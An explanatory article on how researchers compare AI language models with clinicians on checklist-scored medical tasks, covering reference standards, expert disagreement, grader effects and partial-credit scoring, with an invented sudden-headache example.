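# Comparing AI models with human clinicians on checklist-scored medical tasks

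## How a checklist comparison between AI and clinicians works

Researchers and AI companies often test a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) against clinicians by giving both the same written problem, such as a patient's history and the question of what to do next. Someone then scores each answer against a checklist of things a good answer should contain, which many papers call a rubric. The researchers average the scores over many cases to see whether the model or the clinicians scored higher.

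Whether AI models or clinicians score higher can depend on choices researchers make before scoring begins, such as who does the scoring. In *Divergent Realities* (Sengupta and Panda, 2025), ten dermatologists practicing in India and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, each wrote treatment plans for five difficult skin cases, 60 plans in all. The researchers used another model to even out the plans' length and style, checked by hand that no clinical content was lost, and hid who had written each plan. The dermatologists then scored their colleagues' plans and the models' plans from 0 to 10, giving human plans an average of 7.62 and AI plans 7.16. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same 60 plans under the same instructions, the AI plans averaged 7.75 and the human plans 6.79. Under Gemini's scoring, o3 rose from eleventh place out of twelve to first, and the dermatologist whom colleagues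 had ranked first fell to eleventh.

The study used only five cases, and its two models wrote their plans in April 2025, so both are old by now. Both differences have a p-value of 0.0313, or 1 in 32, the lowest a one-sided signed-rank test can give on five pairs. All five cases therefore probably favored the same side in each comparison, but a sixth might not have. Sengupta and Panda suspect that o3 proposed newer treatments that were unfamiliar in Indian practice, which a model judge would recognize and a local dermatologist would mark down. It is just as possible that the dermatologists saw real problems that Gemini missed. The study can't show which explanation is right because the cases had no agreed correct answer.

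The graders in that study also gave a single overall mark, which leaves a lot of room for personal judgment. A written checklist leaves less, but graders using the same checklist can still give different scores. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), three leading models scored the same answers to a set of diagnostic cases using the same 19-point checklist. The average score was 74% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, 59% with GPT-5 and 57% with Claude Opus 4.6. Physicians grading those cases had also given an average score of 74%. A grader who is equally harsh on everyone lowers all the scores without changing their order. The order can change when a grader is harsher on one kind of answer than on the other, as happened with the skin cases.

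### The parts of a comparison

Every study of this type has the same parts, which researchers have to settle in roughly this order: case, task, reference standard, checklist, clinician baseline, grader and summary score. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes NOHARM, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method) that illustrates these parts well.

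The case is the written description of a patient that the answerer receives. Some researchers write their cases from scratch, while others use real ones. Wu and colleagues took 100 real electronic consultations, messages in which a physician asks a specialist for advice, from an academic medical center and kept their gaps and distractions. A 2026 study in *Science* also used real cases, from an emergency department. The task is what the answerer must produce from the case, such as a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms) or a reply to a worried patient. In NOHARM, the task is to write a free-text plan for managing the patient.

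Researchers then need a reference standard, which is the answer or checklist they treat as correct when scoring. Papers often call it the gold standard, which overstates its authority a little, because in most open-ended tasks it is the judgment of a group of experts. For NOHARM, 29 board-certified physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how far the benefit of each outweighed its harm. They produced 12,747 ratings, or three per action.

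The checklist turns that judgment into points for one case. Each item is a criterion, and somebody must decide whether the answer meets it, partly meets it or does not meet it. Criteria rarely count equally. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), a benchmark on women's health, takes off 5 points for a dangerous recommendation and 1 for a formatting lapse.

The wording of a criterion can affect scores, as can its weight. Some criteria combine several requirements, in the form "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split these criteria into separate items and had the same grader mark the same answers again. Scores changed by up to 15.9 percentage points on the conversations that contained a combined criterion, but the ranking of the six models stayed the same. The ranking may be less stable in comparisons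 with clinicians, whom the study did not include and who may structure their answers differently.

The clinician baseline is the score of the clinicians with whom researchers compare the model. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 fully qualified generalists from across the United States, a suitable comparison for cases in which a generalist is waiting to hear from a specialist. Each physician answered six cases: two without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window and two with any tool they liked. Physicians scored higher with AI available than without it, but still below the leading models working alone. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant with physicians who wrote replies to health conversations with unlimited time and the internet, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the model's replies higher. Both studies compare models with physicians,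 but the physicians did different tasks under different conditions.

The grader is the person or program that decides which criteria an answer meets. Physicians are the obvious choice, but their time is expensive. Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimate that grading one answer on their detailed scale takes 15 to 20 minutes. At that rate, the 3,600 answers in the larger phase of their planned study would take 900 to 1,200 hours. The alternative is a model judge, a language model that does the grading. Agha and colleagues plan to use one only if it first agrees closely enough with human raters.

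The last step is to summarize the results from all cases in one score, usually the percentage of available points earned, averaged over cases. Wu and colleagues instead use a combined measure that falls when an answer includes wrong actions or leaves out needed ones, with severe errors counting for more.

The same clinicians can fill more than one of these roles, so this is worth checking. In the dermatology study, the ten dermatologists were both the baseline and the human graders, though none graded their own plans. A physician who helped write a checklist will probably score well on it just from knowing what it contains. Agha and colleagues plan to use four separate groups of clinicians: one to write the cases, one to set the standard, one to score, and a group of five who have never seen the scoring scale to supply the expert baseline. They will also compare the standard-setters' own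 answers with those of the five to estimate how much familiarity with the scale raises scores. They expect results in winter 2027.

### Why multiple-choice exams gave way to checklists

A multiple-choice exam is much simpler to score than a checklist task, because anyone with the answer key can mark it. That largely explains why such exams have long been the standard test of medical AI. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls medical exams "just the most available medical tests out there." The same article cites a review of studies that evaluated language models in health care, in which only 5% of the studies used real patient data. Raji considers exam questions a poor guide to clinical work and says they do not indicate how well even real doctors perform.

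Multiple-choice medical tests also became less useful as models improved. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, describe these tests as increasingly saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate one model from the next. The format also rewards recognizing an answer over producing one, according to Maurya and colleagues, whereas clinicians seeing a patient have no list of options to choose from.

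Free-text answers have no answer key. Researchers could compare each answer with one ideal answer, but *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, rejects that approach because several different replies may be clinically appropriate at the same point in a consultation. A checklist avoids much of this problem because two plans that differ in wording and order can both earn the points for requesting a blood test and stopping a drug.

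In the 1970s, the medical educator Ronald Harden developed the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students perform a clinical task at each of several stations and an examiner marks them in a standard way. *Standardized examinees* describes the checklists of one surgical OSCE. Each checklist had five items worth up to 5 points apiece. Students got 5 points for completing an item without help, 3 for completing it with the examiner's help, and 1 for failing to complete it even with help. The pass mark was 17 out of 25, and students had nine minutes.

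*Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a study of OSCEs in Saudi Arabia, explains that having a panel of experts agree on the critical items makes marking more objective, but that the items often fail to show why a student did badly. Many examiners therefore also give an overall rating, which is more open to bias. Comparisons of AI with clinicians adopted the expert panel and the list of items, but not always the time limit. A student with nine minutes has to decide what matters most, whereas a model that writes a page in a few seconds can mention nearly everything.

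### An example: the sudden headache

The following example and its point values are invented, and later sections refer back to them. A patient comes to a primary care clinic with a sudden headache, the worst of their life. It could be caused by bleeding around the brain, which can kill and can recur within hours, so the patient needs to go to an emergency department immediately. The task is to say what the clinic should do. A panel of physicians has written a checklist with seven criteria that add points and one that subtracts them.

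Answer X briefly states that this may be bleeding around the brain and that the patient must go to the emergency department now for an urgent CT scan of the head. Answer Y is much longer. It identifies the same danger, recommends the same urgent scan, and also covers blood thinners, blood pressure, a neurological examination, a clear explanation for the patient and a warning not to drive. But it leaves the clinic to arrange the scan and never recommends emergency care.

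| Criterion | Points | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the patient to the emergency department now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Names bleeding around the brain as the concern | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks for an urgent CT scan of the head | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks about blood thinners | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Checks blood pressure and does a neurological examination | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains the situation in plain words | 2 | 0 | 2 |
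| Tells the patient not to drive | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Advises painkillers and a review in some days | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **35 available** | **24** | **25** |

The basic score is the points that an answer earns, divided by the maximum positive points:

score = points earned ÷ maximum positive points

X scores 24/35, or 69%, and Y scores 25/35, or 71%. According to Dixit and Hosseini, HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria, uses the same arithmetic; other benchmarks use other rules. The penalty is subtracted from the points earned but left out of the denominator, so a bad enough answer can score below zero. An answer that explained things well but advised painkillers and a review in a few days would earn 2 − 8 = −6 points, or −17%, which some benchmarks would raise to 0.

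So Y wins by one point out of 35, even though it doesn't send the patient to the emergency department and most physicians would presumably prefer X. The result also depends on which items the panel chose to list. If the panel had thought the warning about driving too minor to include, the maximum would be 33, and the same answers would score 24/33 (73%) for X and 23/33 (70%) for Y.

Suppose that a physician wrote X and a language model wrote Y. The lengths would be realistic, since the clinicians who wrote reference answers for Maurya and colleagues averaged 94 words and typical model answers run to between 200 and 500. Real data also show a similar pattern of hits and misses. Ismail and colleagues wrote five deliberately hard cases with 184 criteria in total and tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on them. The models met 80% to 90% of the criteria with the lightest weight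 but only 32% to 42% of those with the heaviest, which the clinicians had marked as critical. Five cases chosen for their difficulty cannot show how common this is. Still, a model can earn nearly all the small points on a checklist while missing most of the large ones, and a single percentage does not reveal this.

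## Who decides what the correct answer is

The checklist for the sudden headache came from one panel of physicians, and another panel could reasonably have written a different one. Suppose a second panel gives the same points for emergency care, the possible bleeding, the scan and the blood thinners. But these physicians leave out the examination, the plain explanation and the warning about driving, because they think the clinic's only job is to get the patient to a hospital quickly. The maximum falls from 35 points to 28. Answer X keeps its 24 points because it earned none for the three missing items. Answer Y earned all seven points for those items, so its score falls from 25 to 18.

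| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 24/35 = 69% | 24/28 = 86% |
| Answer Y | 25/35 = 71% | 18/28 = 64% |

With the same two answers, the model narrowly beats the physician under one panel's scoring and loses by more than 20 percentage points under the other's. Later events won't show which panel was right, because a scan can show whether the patient had a bleed but not whether a warning about driving deserves two points.

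Instead of using a panel, some researchers take the reference standard from a diagnosis later confirmed by tissue examination or the patient's outcome, the published solution to a case, the record of the care a patient received, a clinical guideline or a single expert. All of these work well on easy cases, but they fail in different ways on hard ones.

### Checking a diagnosis

A diagnosis is the easiest kind of answer to check, because the patient usually either has the disease or doesn't, and someone may eventually find out. For many cancers, a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope, and the clinician's or model's earlier diagnosis can then be checked against the result.

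Even a "tissue-confirmed" diagnosis can be an expert opinion, because pathologists have to make a judgment when a sample looks abnormal but is not clearly cancer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research on breast biopsies in which pathologists gave the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline category. The reference diagnosis was the consensus of a few expert pathologists. In another study the paper cites, pathologists who read the same atypia sample twice agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

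The patient's later course can also settle a diagnosis, but only if someone followed the patient and recorded the result accurately. In the editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues warn that diagnoses made in retrospect can add noise and systematic bias. They recommend using post-mortem findings where these exist, and several expert opinions rather than one.

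Researchers who need many difficult cases with known answers often use published ones. The *New England Journal of Medicine* prints Clinical Pathological Conferences, in which a physician reasons through a case before readers learn the diagnosis. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that these are "amongst the most challenging diagnostic puzzles in medicine." The 2026 *Science* study that drew on emergency department cases also used these conferences.

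The final diagnosis in a published case usually has good evidence behind it. The rest of the article is largely one specialist's reasoning, so a checklist built from it will give higher scores to people who reason like that specialist. Published answers can also be poor. In *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 open medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that some newer models were able to correct a bad reference answer while grading against it. They call this both a benefit and an issue. The model's correction may well be right, but readers can no longer tell whether the score is based on the reference answer or on the correction.

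The easiest reference standard to obtain is the treating clinician's conclusion, because every real case comes with one. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* compared three models with both the clinic doctor's primary diagnosis and a separate reference diagnosis for each of 120 patients. The two diagnoses agreed for 109 patients (90.8%), but the choice between them changed which model matched the most patients. Microsoft Copilot matched the clinic doctor's diagnosis for 76 patients and ChatGPT-5.2 for 74, while ChatGPT-5.2 matched the reference diagnosis for 78 patients and Copilot for 76.

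A difference of two patients could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that either model is better. The more serious problem is that if the clinic doctor's diagnosis is used as the answer key, the doctor scores 120 out of 120 by definition, even though the reference diagnosis was different for 11 of the patients.

### Why management questions rarely have a confirmable answer

Management means everything a clinician decides to do about a patient, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the person to a hospital. Suppose the patient with the headache goes to the emergency department and the scan is clear. Sending the patient was still the right decision, because nobody at the clinic could have ruled out a bleed. Sending the patient home with painkillers would have been a bad decision, even though the patient would have been fine.

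Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under a different plan, so one outcome reveals little about whether a decision was correct. Randomized trials get around this by comparing large groups, but nobody is likely to run a trial for every item on a checklist. Physicians who agree about the risks may also weigh them differently. One may be willing to scan a hundred healthy people to avoid missing a single bleed, while another may think that is too many.

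Clinical guidelines solve part of this problem. A professional body has experts review the trials and then publishes recommendations, which researchers can turn into criteria. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links every criterion that makes a medical claim to a specific passage in a specific version of a source. Anyone who doubts a criterion can look up the passage. The version matters because guidelines change.

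The link is less helpful when someone has to apply a general rule to a particular patient. Three physicians in that study separately marked whether answers met the criteria. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would make them agree on 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Kappa for the individual physicians was 0.64 to 0.81 on criteria about citing the right evidence, but 0.48 to 0.69 on criteria about applying it.

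Guidelines also have gaps, and someone has to decide what to do with a case that falls into one. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately tests such cases. Its benchmark has 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease, 75 of whom lack at least one drug that could protect their kidneys. The task is to notice the 105 missing drugs. One type is the renin-angiotensin system inhibitor, a common blood pressure medicine. KDIGO, the international body that writes kidney guidelines, recommends starting it in suitable patients whose filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, is at least 15. Below 15, its 2024 guideline neither recommends nor discourages starting the drug.

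Yeh and colleagues wrote their own rule that these patients should still get the drug unless the case recorded a reason against it. Twenty of the 105 omissions depended on this rule. The models' instructions were to follow KDIGO, and they described the drug's use in general terms but did not include the rule. Grok 4.1 Fast named the drug in 17 of the 20 cases, GPT-5.4 in 11, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 in two each. GPT-5.4 recommended it for all 11 patients who were not on dialysis and for none of the nine who were. The models gave a reason all 48 times they left the drug out.

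| Model | Study's own rule (105 omissions) | Without the dialysis patients (96) | Only where KDIGO recommends the drug (85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 88.5% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0% | 87.5% | 96.5% |

The gap between the best and worst model shrinks from 17 percentage points to 3.5 when the contested cases are excluded. Yeh and colleagues state that low adherence to their rule doesn't mean low safety, and they consider GPT-5.4's policy on dialysis defensible. A reader who saw only the overall percentages would probably conclude that two of the models often miss an important drug.

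The same benchmark shows the weakness of relying on a single expert. One investigator, a kidney specialist, built the key alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote out the cases and the reasoning behind the correct answers under the team's rules, so the researchers excluded Claude from the test. A second kidney specialist classified a sample of the models' answers and agreed perfectly with the investigator on which omissions the models had found (kappa 1.000 over 88 ratings). But the second specialist had the investigator's list of correct answers, so their agreement shows that two people can apply the key in the same way, not that a second specialist would have written the same key independently.

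### How far experts disagree

A panel like the one behind NOHARM protects against one person's quirks, but panels reach their verdicts in different ways. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used a vote without discussion. Two physicians judged most of the answers, and a tenth physician added a vote when there was no majority, so one physician's opinion decided what counted as correct for many of the disputed answers.

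In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026), a senior cardiologist wrote 30 short descriptions of outpatients. Three other cardiologists separately classified each patient's cardiovascular risk as low to moderate, high, or very high under European guidelines. They initially disagreed on three patients and settled those cases by discussion.

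The case designers expected about 15 of the 30 patients to fall in the lowest category, nine in the middle and six in the highest, but the committee placed five, 13 and 12 in those categories. At least ten patients therefore moved from their planned category. A study that used the planned categories as its answer key would have scored everyone against a rather different standard.

Eight other clinicians (three family doctors, three internal medicine specialists and two cardiologists) then classified the same patients. Ferreira Santos and colleagues measured each clinician's agreement with the committee using a weighted kappa, in which a miss by two categories counts four times as much as a miss by one. The scores ranged from 0.15, barely better than chance, to 0.93. The kappa for all 240 ratings together was 0.52.

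Individual clinicians differed enormously, but not mainly over hard judgment calls. For 20 of the 30 patients, the guidelines prescribe a formula that estimates risk from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors. When the researchers ran this formula in a spreadsheet, using the values the models had extracted for those patients, every model's agreement with the committee rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. So the committee's answers were close to the formula's results, while many of the clinicians' answers were not.

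Whether a model outperforms clinicians depends heavily on which clinician it is compared with. GPT-4o, the best of the 11 models, scored 0.69, well above the clinician who scored 0.15 and well below the one who scored 0.93. Ferreira Santos and colleagues write that five models equaled or exceeded the pooled clinician score, although their results table shows eight models at 0.52 or above. Six models also made at least one two-category error, such as calling a very-high-risk patient low risk, and no clinician did.

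The largest study of expert disagreement in this field uses HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 collection of health conversations, for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. In one part of the project, physicians read a model's answer and judged whether it met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

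Most of the physicians' agreement would be expected by chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two graders passing criteria at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. Their disagreement also limits how closely any judge can match them. When two graders disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so even a perfect judge would agree with a randomly chosen physician only about 89% of the time.

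Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to find out why the marks differed. Differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in met and not-met marks. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being judged explained 15.8% of the variation, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

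Some of that 81.8% reflects differences in whether the answers met a criterion, not disagreement between physicians, because the analysis includes no term for how good each answer was. In a separate analysis of the disagreements themselves, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion explained much.

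A group of physicians had labeled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the question was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, and the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high. Where the conversation was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty.

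This is surprising if one expects disagreement to come from hard medical questions. A likely explanation is that physicians can agree that the evidence is mixed, and then agree on whether an answer admits it. When they don't know the patient's age or medications, each fills in the gap differently. A fuller case description should therefore make a reference standard somewhat more reliable, but it would not solve the problem, because the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

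In 94% of the cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so when they disagreed there was no majority to take as the correct answer. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement reflects stable differences of opinion and how much comes from physicians who would judge the same case differently on another day.

### Script concordance tests

Most reference standards reduce a divided panel's answers to one correct answer, so the disagreement is lost. The script concordance test, long used in medical education, keeps it. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes how to write one. The test-taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or plan, then receives a new piece of information. They rate how this information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the plan, usually on a five-point scale from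 −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced physicians answers the same questions, and test-takers get credit according to how many panel members chose their answer.

Suppose that the patient with the sudden headache may have bleeding around the brain, and that a CT scan two days later is normal. Such a scan makes a bleed less likely, but scans become worse at showing blood as time passes. Of ten panel members, three choose −2, five choose −1 and two choose 0. The usual rule divides the votes for each answer by the votes for the most popular one:

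| Answer | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (much less likely) | 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| −1 (somewhat less likely) | 5 | 5/5 = 1 |
| 0 (no change) | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| +1 or +2 (more likely) | 0 | 0 |

The main evidence for the method is that scores rise with experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave the test to 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6, residents (doctors in specialist training) 71.2 and radiation oncologists 76.7. This is encouraging but partly expected, because the test rewards thinking like experienced doctors.

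In 2025 McCoy and colleagues published a version for language models in the journal *NEJM AI*. It has 750 questions from ten sets of tests, and the researchers had results from 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 fully trained attending physicians. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an early version of the work, covered four models, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%. The published version covered ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The ranking is out of date because all of these models are now far behind the best available, but the scoring question still applies.

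McCoy and colleagues found that the models chose extreme answers too often, which they interpret as overconfidence. An older criticism of the method suggests another possible reason for the low scores. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) showed in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* that extreme answers earn less credit on average than middle ones. When they rescored an earlier test, they found that people could have raised their marks a great deal by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question without reading it would have beaten most of the people who used the scale properly.

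A low score may therefore mean that a model misjudges new evidence, that it uses the ends of the scale more often than doctors do, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by rescoring every answer on only three options (less likely, no change, more likely) and checking whether the physicians still score higher.

Lineberry and colleagues also objected that the scoring key can contradict itself. If half of a panel thinks a finding makes a disease more likely and the other half thinks it makes it less likely, both answers can earn full credit, although they can't both be right. They added that studies of the method had mostly ignored the error that comes from the choice of panel members, since a different panel would have produced a different key. They concluded that researchers should not add up scores this way.

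The panel problem gets worse as panels shrink, because each member's choice affects the scores more. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency room reasoning, uses three emergency physicians in its version of the format because specialists' time is scarce. Under the proportional rule, if all three chose the same answer, any other answer would get no credit. If one of them switched to a different answer, that answer would get half credit.

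### Can a model beat clinicians when clinicians wrote the key?

Some people think that such comparisons are circular and that the outcome is fixed in advance. The argument goes like this:

1. Clinicians decided what the key contains.
2. An answer earns points only by agreeing with the key.
3. A perfect score therefore means perfect agreement with clinicians.
4. Nothing can agree with clinicians more than clinicians themselves do.
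5. So no model can score higher than clinicians.

The first three steps are sound whenever a panel wrote the key. The fourth is wrong because it uses "clinicians" for two different groups. The panel often has plenty of time, reference books and a chance to talk, while the clinicians in the baseline answer alone and often quickly. Individual clinicians do not agree perfectly with a panel of their colleagues (the pooled kappa in the cardiovascular study was 0.52), so a model can agree with the panel more than they do.

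This can happen even when the baseline consists of the panel members themselves, as in the scan question. Three of them earn 0.6, five earn 1 and two earn 0.4, so their average score on their own key is 76%. A model that picks the most popular answer gets 100%. It can do this by being good at guessing which answer will be most popular, without knowing anything that the physicians don't.

When a panel decides the correct answers, no model can outscore it, and a model that is right where the panel is wrong loses points. A model that outscores the clinician baseline agrees with the panel more than the typical individual clinician does. Whether that makes it a better clinician depends on how good the panel's opinion is.

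The circularity can also favor the clinicians when they helped to set the answer key. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Days to Minutes*, with an AI agent that sorts blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients at home by urgency. Six clinicians rated 500 readings, with three clinicians rating each one. The majority verdict served as the standard, so it included each clinician's own votes but not the agent's.

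Clinicians who help set the answer key can have a large advantage when they are scored against it. Suppose three clinicians answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time independently of the others, and the majority answer becomes the key. Each clinician matches the key 84% of the time, because a match requires only that at least one of the other two gives the same answer. A model that is also right 80% of the time, independently of the clinicians, but has no vote matches the key only 74% of the time. The clinician therefore appears ten points better than an equally accurate model.

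A leave-one-out test corrects this problem. The researchers take one clinician off the panel, build the answer key from the remaining ones, and score both that clinician and the model against it. They repeat this for each clinician and average the results. In the scan question, leaving out each member's own vote lowers the panel's average from 76% to 66%, while the model that picks −1 still gets 100%.

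With this method, Kim and colleagues found that the agent caught 97.5% of the emergencies and the individual clinicians 60.0%. The gap is too big for the scoring method alone to explain, but the comparison has other weaknesses. The agent rated 22.5% of readings as more urgent than the clinicians' majority did and 8.1% as less urgent, and a system that raises more alarms will catch more emergencies. The clinicians also worked from prepared summaries, while the agent could search the patient's full record. The researchers work mainly for AnsibleHealth, which developed the agent.

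The result of a leave-one-out test can also depend on what counts as a match. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) used 78 sets of photos that people had taken of their own skin problems. Three dermatologists had each listed up to three likely diagnoses for every case. Dolphin and Knowles held out each dermatologist in turn and allowed the model only as many guesses as that dermatologist had made. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best of the three inexpensive models they tested.

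| What counts as a match | Held-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Any guess is on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| The top guess is on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% |
| Any guess is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| The top guess is the colleagues' joint first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% |

The model scores six points below the dermatologists on the loosest measure and equals them on the strictest, so the results could be used to support a claim that AI matches dermatologists or that it doesn't. The dermatologists also do badly on the strict measures when judged against their own colleagues, agreeing on the leading diagnosis less than a third of the time. The equal scores there mostly reflect how hard photos of this kind are to diagnose. The 78 cases were harder than average because the public data did not record which dermatologist gave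 which diagnosis, and the researchers could work this out for only some of the cases.

The human score in such a test depends heavily on the task. Zhao and colleagues, whose criteria point to guideline passages, compared each physician's marks with a key made from the other two physicians' marks. The average macro-F1, which balances false positives and false negatives in each category, was 0.904 out of 1. The same kind of comparison gave 0.625 in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), where physicians scored models' answers on safety and effectiveness. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the guideline passages. A model that scored 0.8 would look worse than a physician on the first benchmark and much better on the second.

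Leaving each person out of the key used to judge them also allows a more modest question than who is better, which is whether a model differs from clinicians more than they differ from one another. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses the decisions of 25 physicians to estimate how much weight each gives to different values. It then measures how far each physician is from the pooled profile of the others, and how far each model is from the physicians as a group. A model is an ordinary member of the group in this respect if many physicians are at least as far away as it is, and an outlier if hardly any are. Being an outlier is not necessarily a fault, but someone should find out why the model differs.

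A leave-one-out test removes the advantage clinicians get from grading themselves, but it can't detect an error they all share. Suppose every dermatologist in a region still prefers an older treatment. They will agree with each other and score well, while a model that recommends a better, newer treatment will score badly. Sengupta and Panda suspected something like this when the Indian dermatologists marked down o3's treatment plans. Adding more dermatologists from the same region would not have settled the question, but evidence from trials of the treatments might have.

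## How partial credit is assigned

After a panel agrees on a checklist, someone still has to choose how to score answers that meet only part of it. In the headache example, that choice determines which answer scores higher. Answer X, the short one, met three of the seven criteria that add points, including the emergency referral. Answer Y, the long one, met all of them except the referral. Neither answer advised painkillers and a later review, so neither lost points.

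| Rule | How it works | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion | Fails | Fails |
| Share of criteria met | Criteria met ÷ criteria on the list | 3/7 = 43% | 6/7 = 86% |
| Weighted points | Points earned ÷ maximum positive points | 24/35 = 69% | 25/35 = 71% |
| Weighted points, emergency referral raised from 10 to 30 | Same formula | 44/55 = 80% | 25/55 = 45% |
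| Must-pass criterion (the referral) | Fail if the answer misses it, whatever else it contains | Passes | Fails |

Y leads by 43 percentage points when every criterion counts equally and trails by 35 when the referral is worth 30 points. Each scoring rule implies a judgment about how much each part of an answer matters to the patient.

### Counting criteria

The all-or-nothing rule suits a short list of steps that are all essential, such as the identity checks before a blood transfusion, but on a longer list it fails nearly everyone. An answerer who meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, has a 70% chance of meeting every criterion on a seven-item list and a 4% chance on a 62-item list, the longest that Ismail and colleagues wrote for their five hard cases. The rule also gives X and Y the same score as a blank page.

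Counting the share of criteria met avoids this, but it is fair only if the criteria are about equally valuable. Here that would mean a warning not to drive is worth as much as sending a patient with a possible brain bleed to a hospital. The score also depends on how finely the panel divides its items. The headache checklist has a single criterion for checking blood pressure and doing a neurological examination. If the panel had split it in two, Y would have scored 7/8 (88%) and X 3/8 (38%), increasing the gap to 50 points without any change in either answer.

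Some researchers add a middle mark for criteria that an answer partly meets. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives most kinds of criterion 1 if met, 0.5 if partly met, 0 if omitted and −0.5 if the answer gets the point wrong. It then scales the sum to run from 0 to 100. One answer from the medical model Baichuan-M2-32B met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 7, or about 36%. Counting the partly met criteria as met would have raised the score to 57%, and counting them as not met would have lowered it to 14%.

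The value of one half is a convention, and graders have to decide where it applies. Y recommended an urgent scan but left it to the clinic to arrange. One grader might count the referral as partly met, which would raise Y's share from 86% to 93%. Another might count it as an error because it keeps a patient in danger away from emergency care, which would lower the share to 79%.

### Weighted points and HealthBench

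Weights let a panel count some criteria more than others. They also let an answer make up for missing a large item by collecting small ones. X and Y both earned the points for naming the bleed and requesting the scan. X also made the referral, and Y included the four smaller items instead, which are worth 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 points. Y therefore scores higher than X if the referral is worth 10 points, the same if it is worth 11 and lower if it is worth 12.

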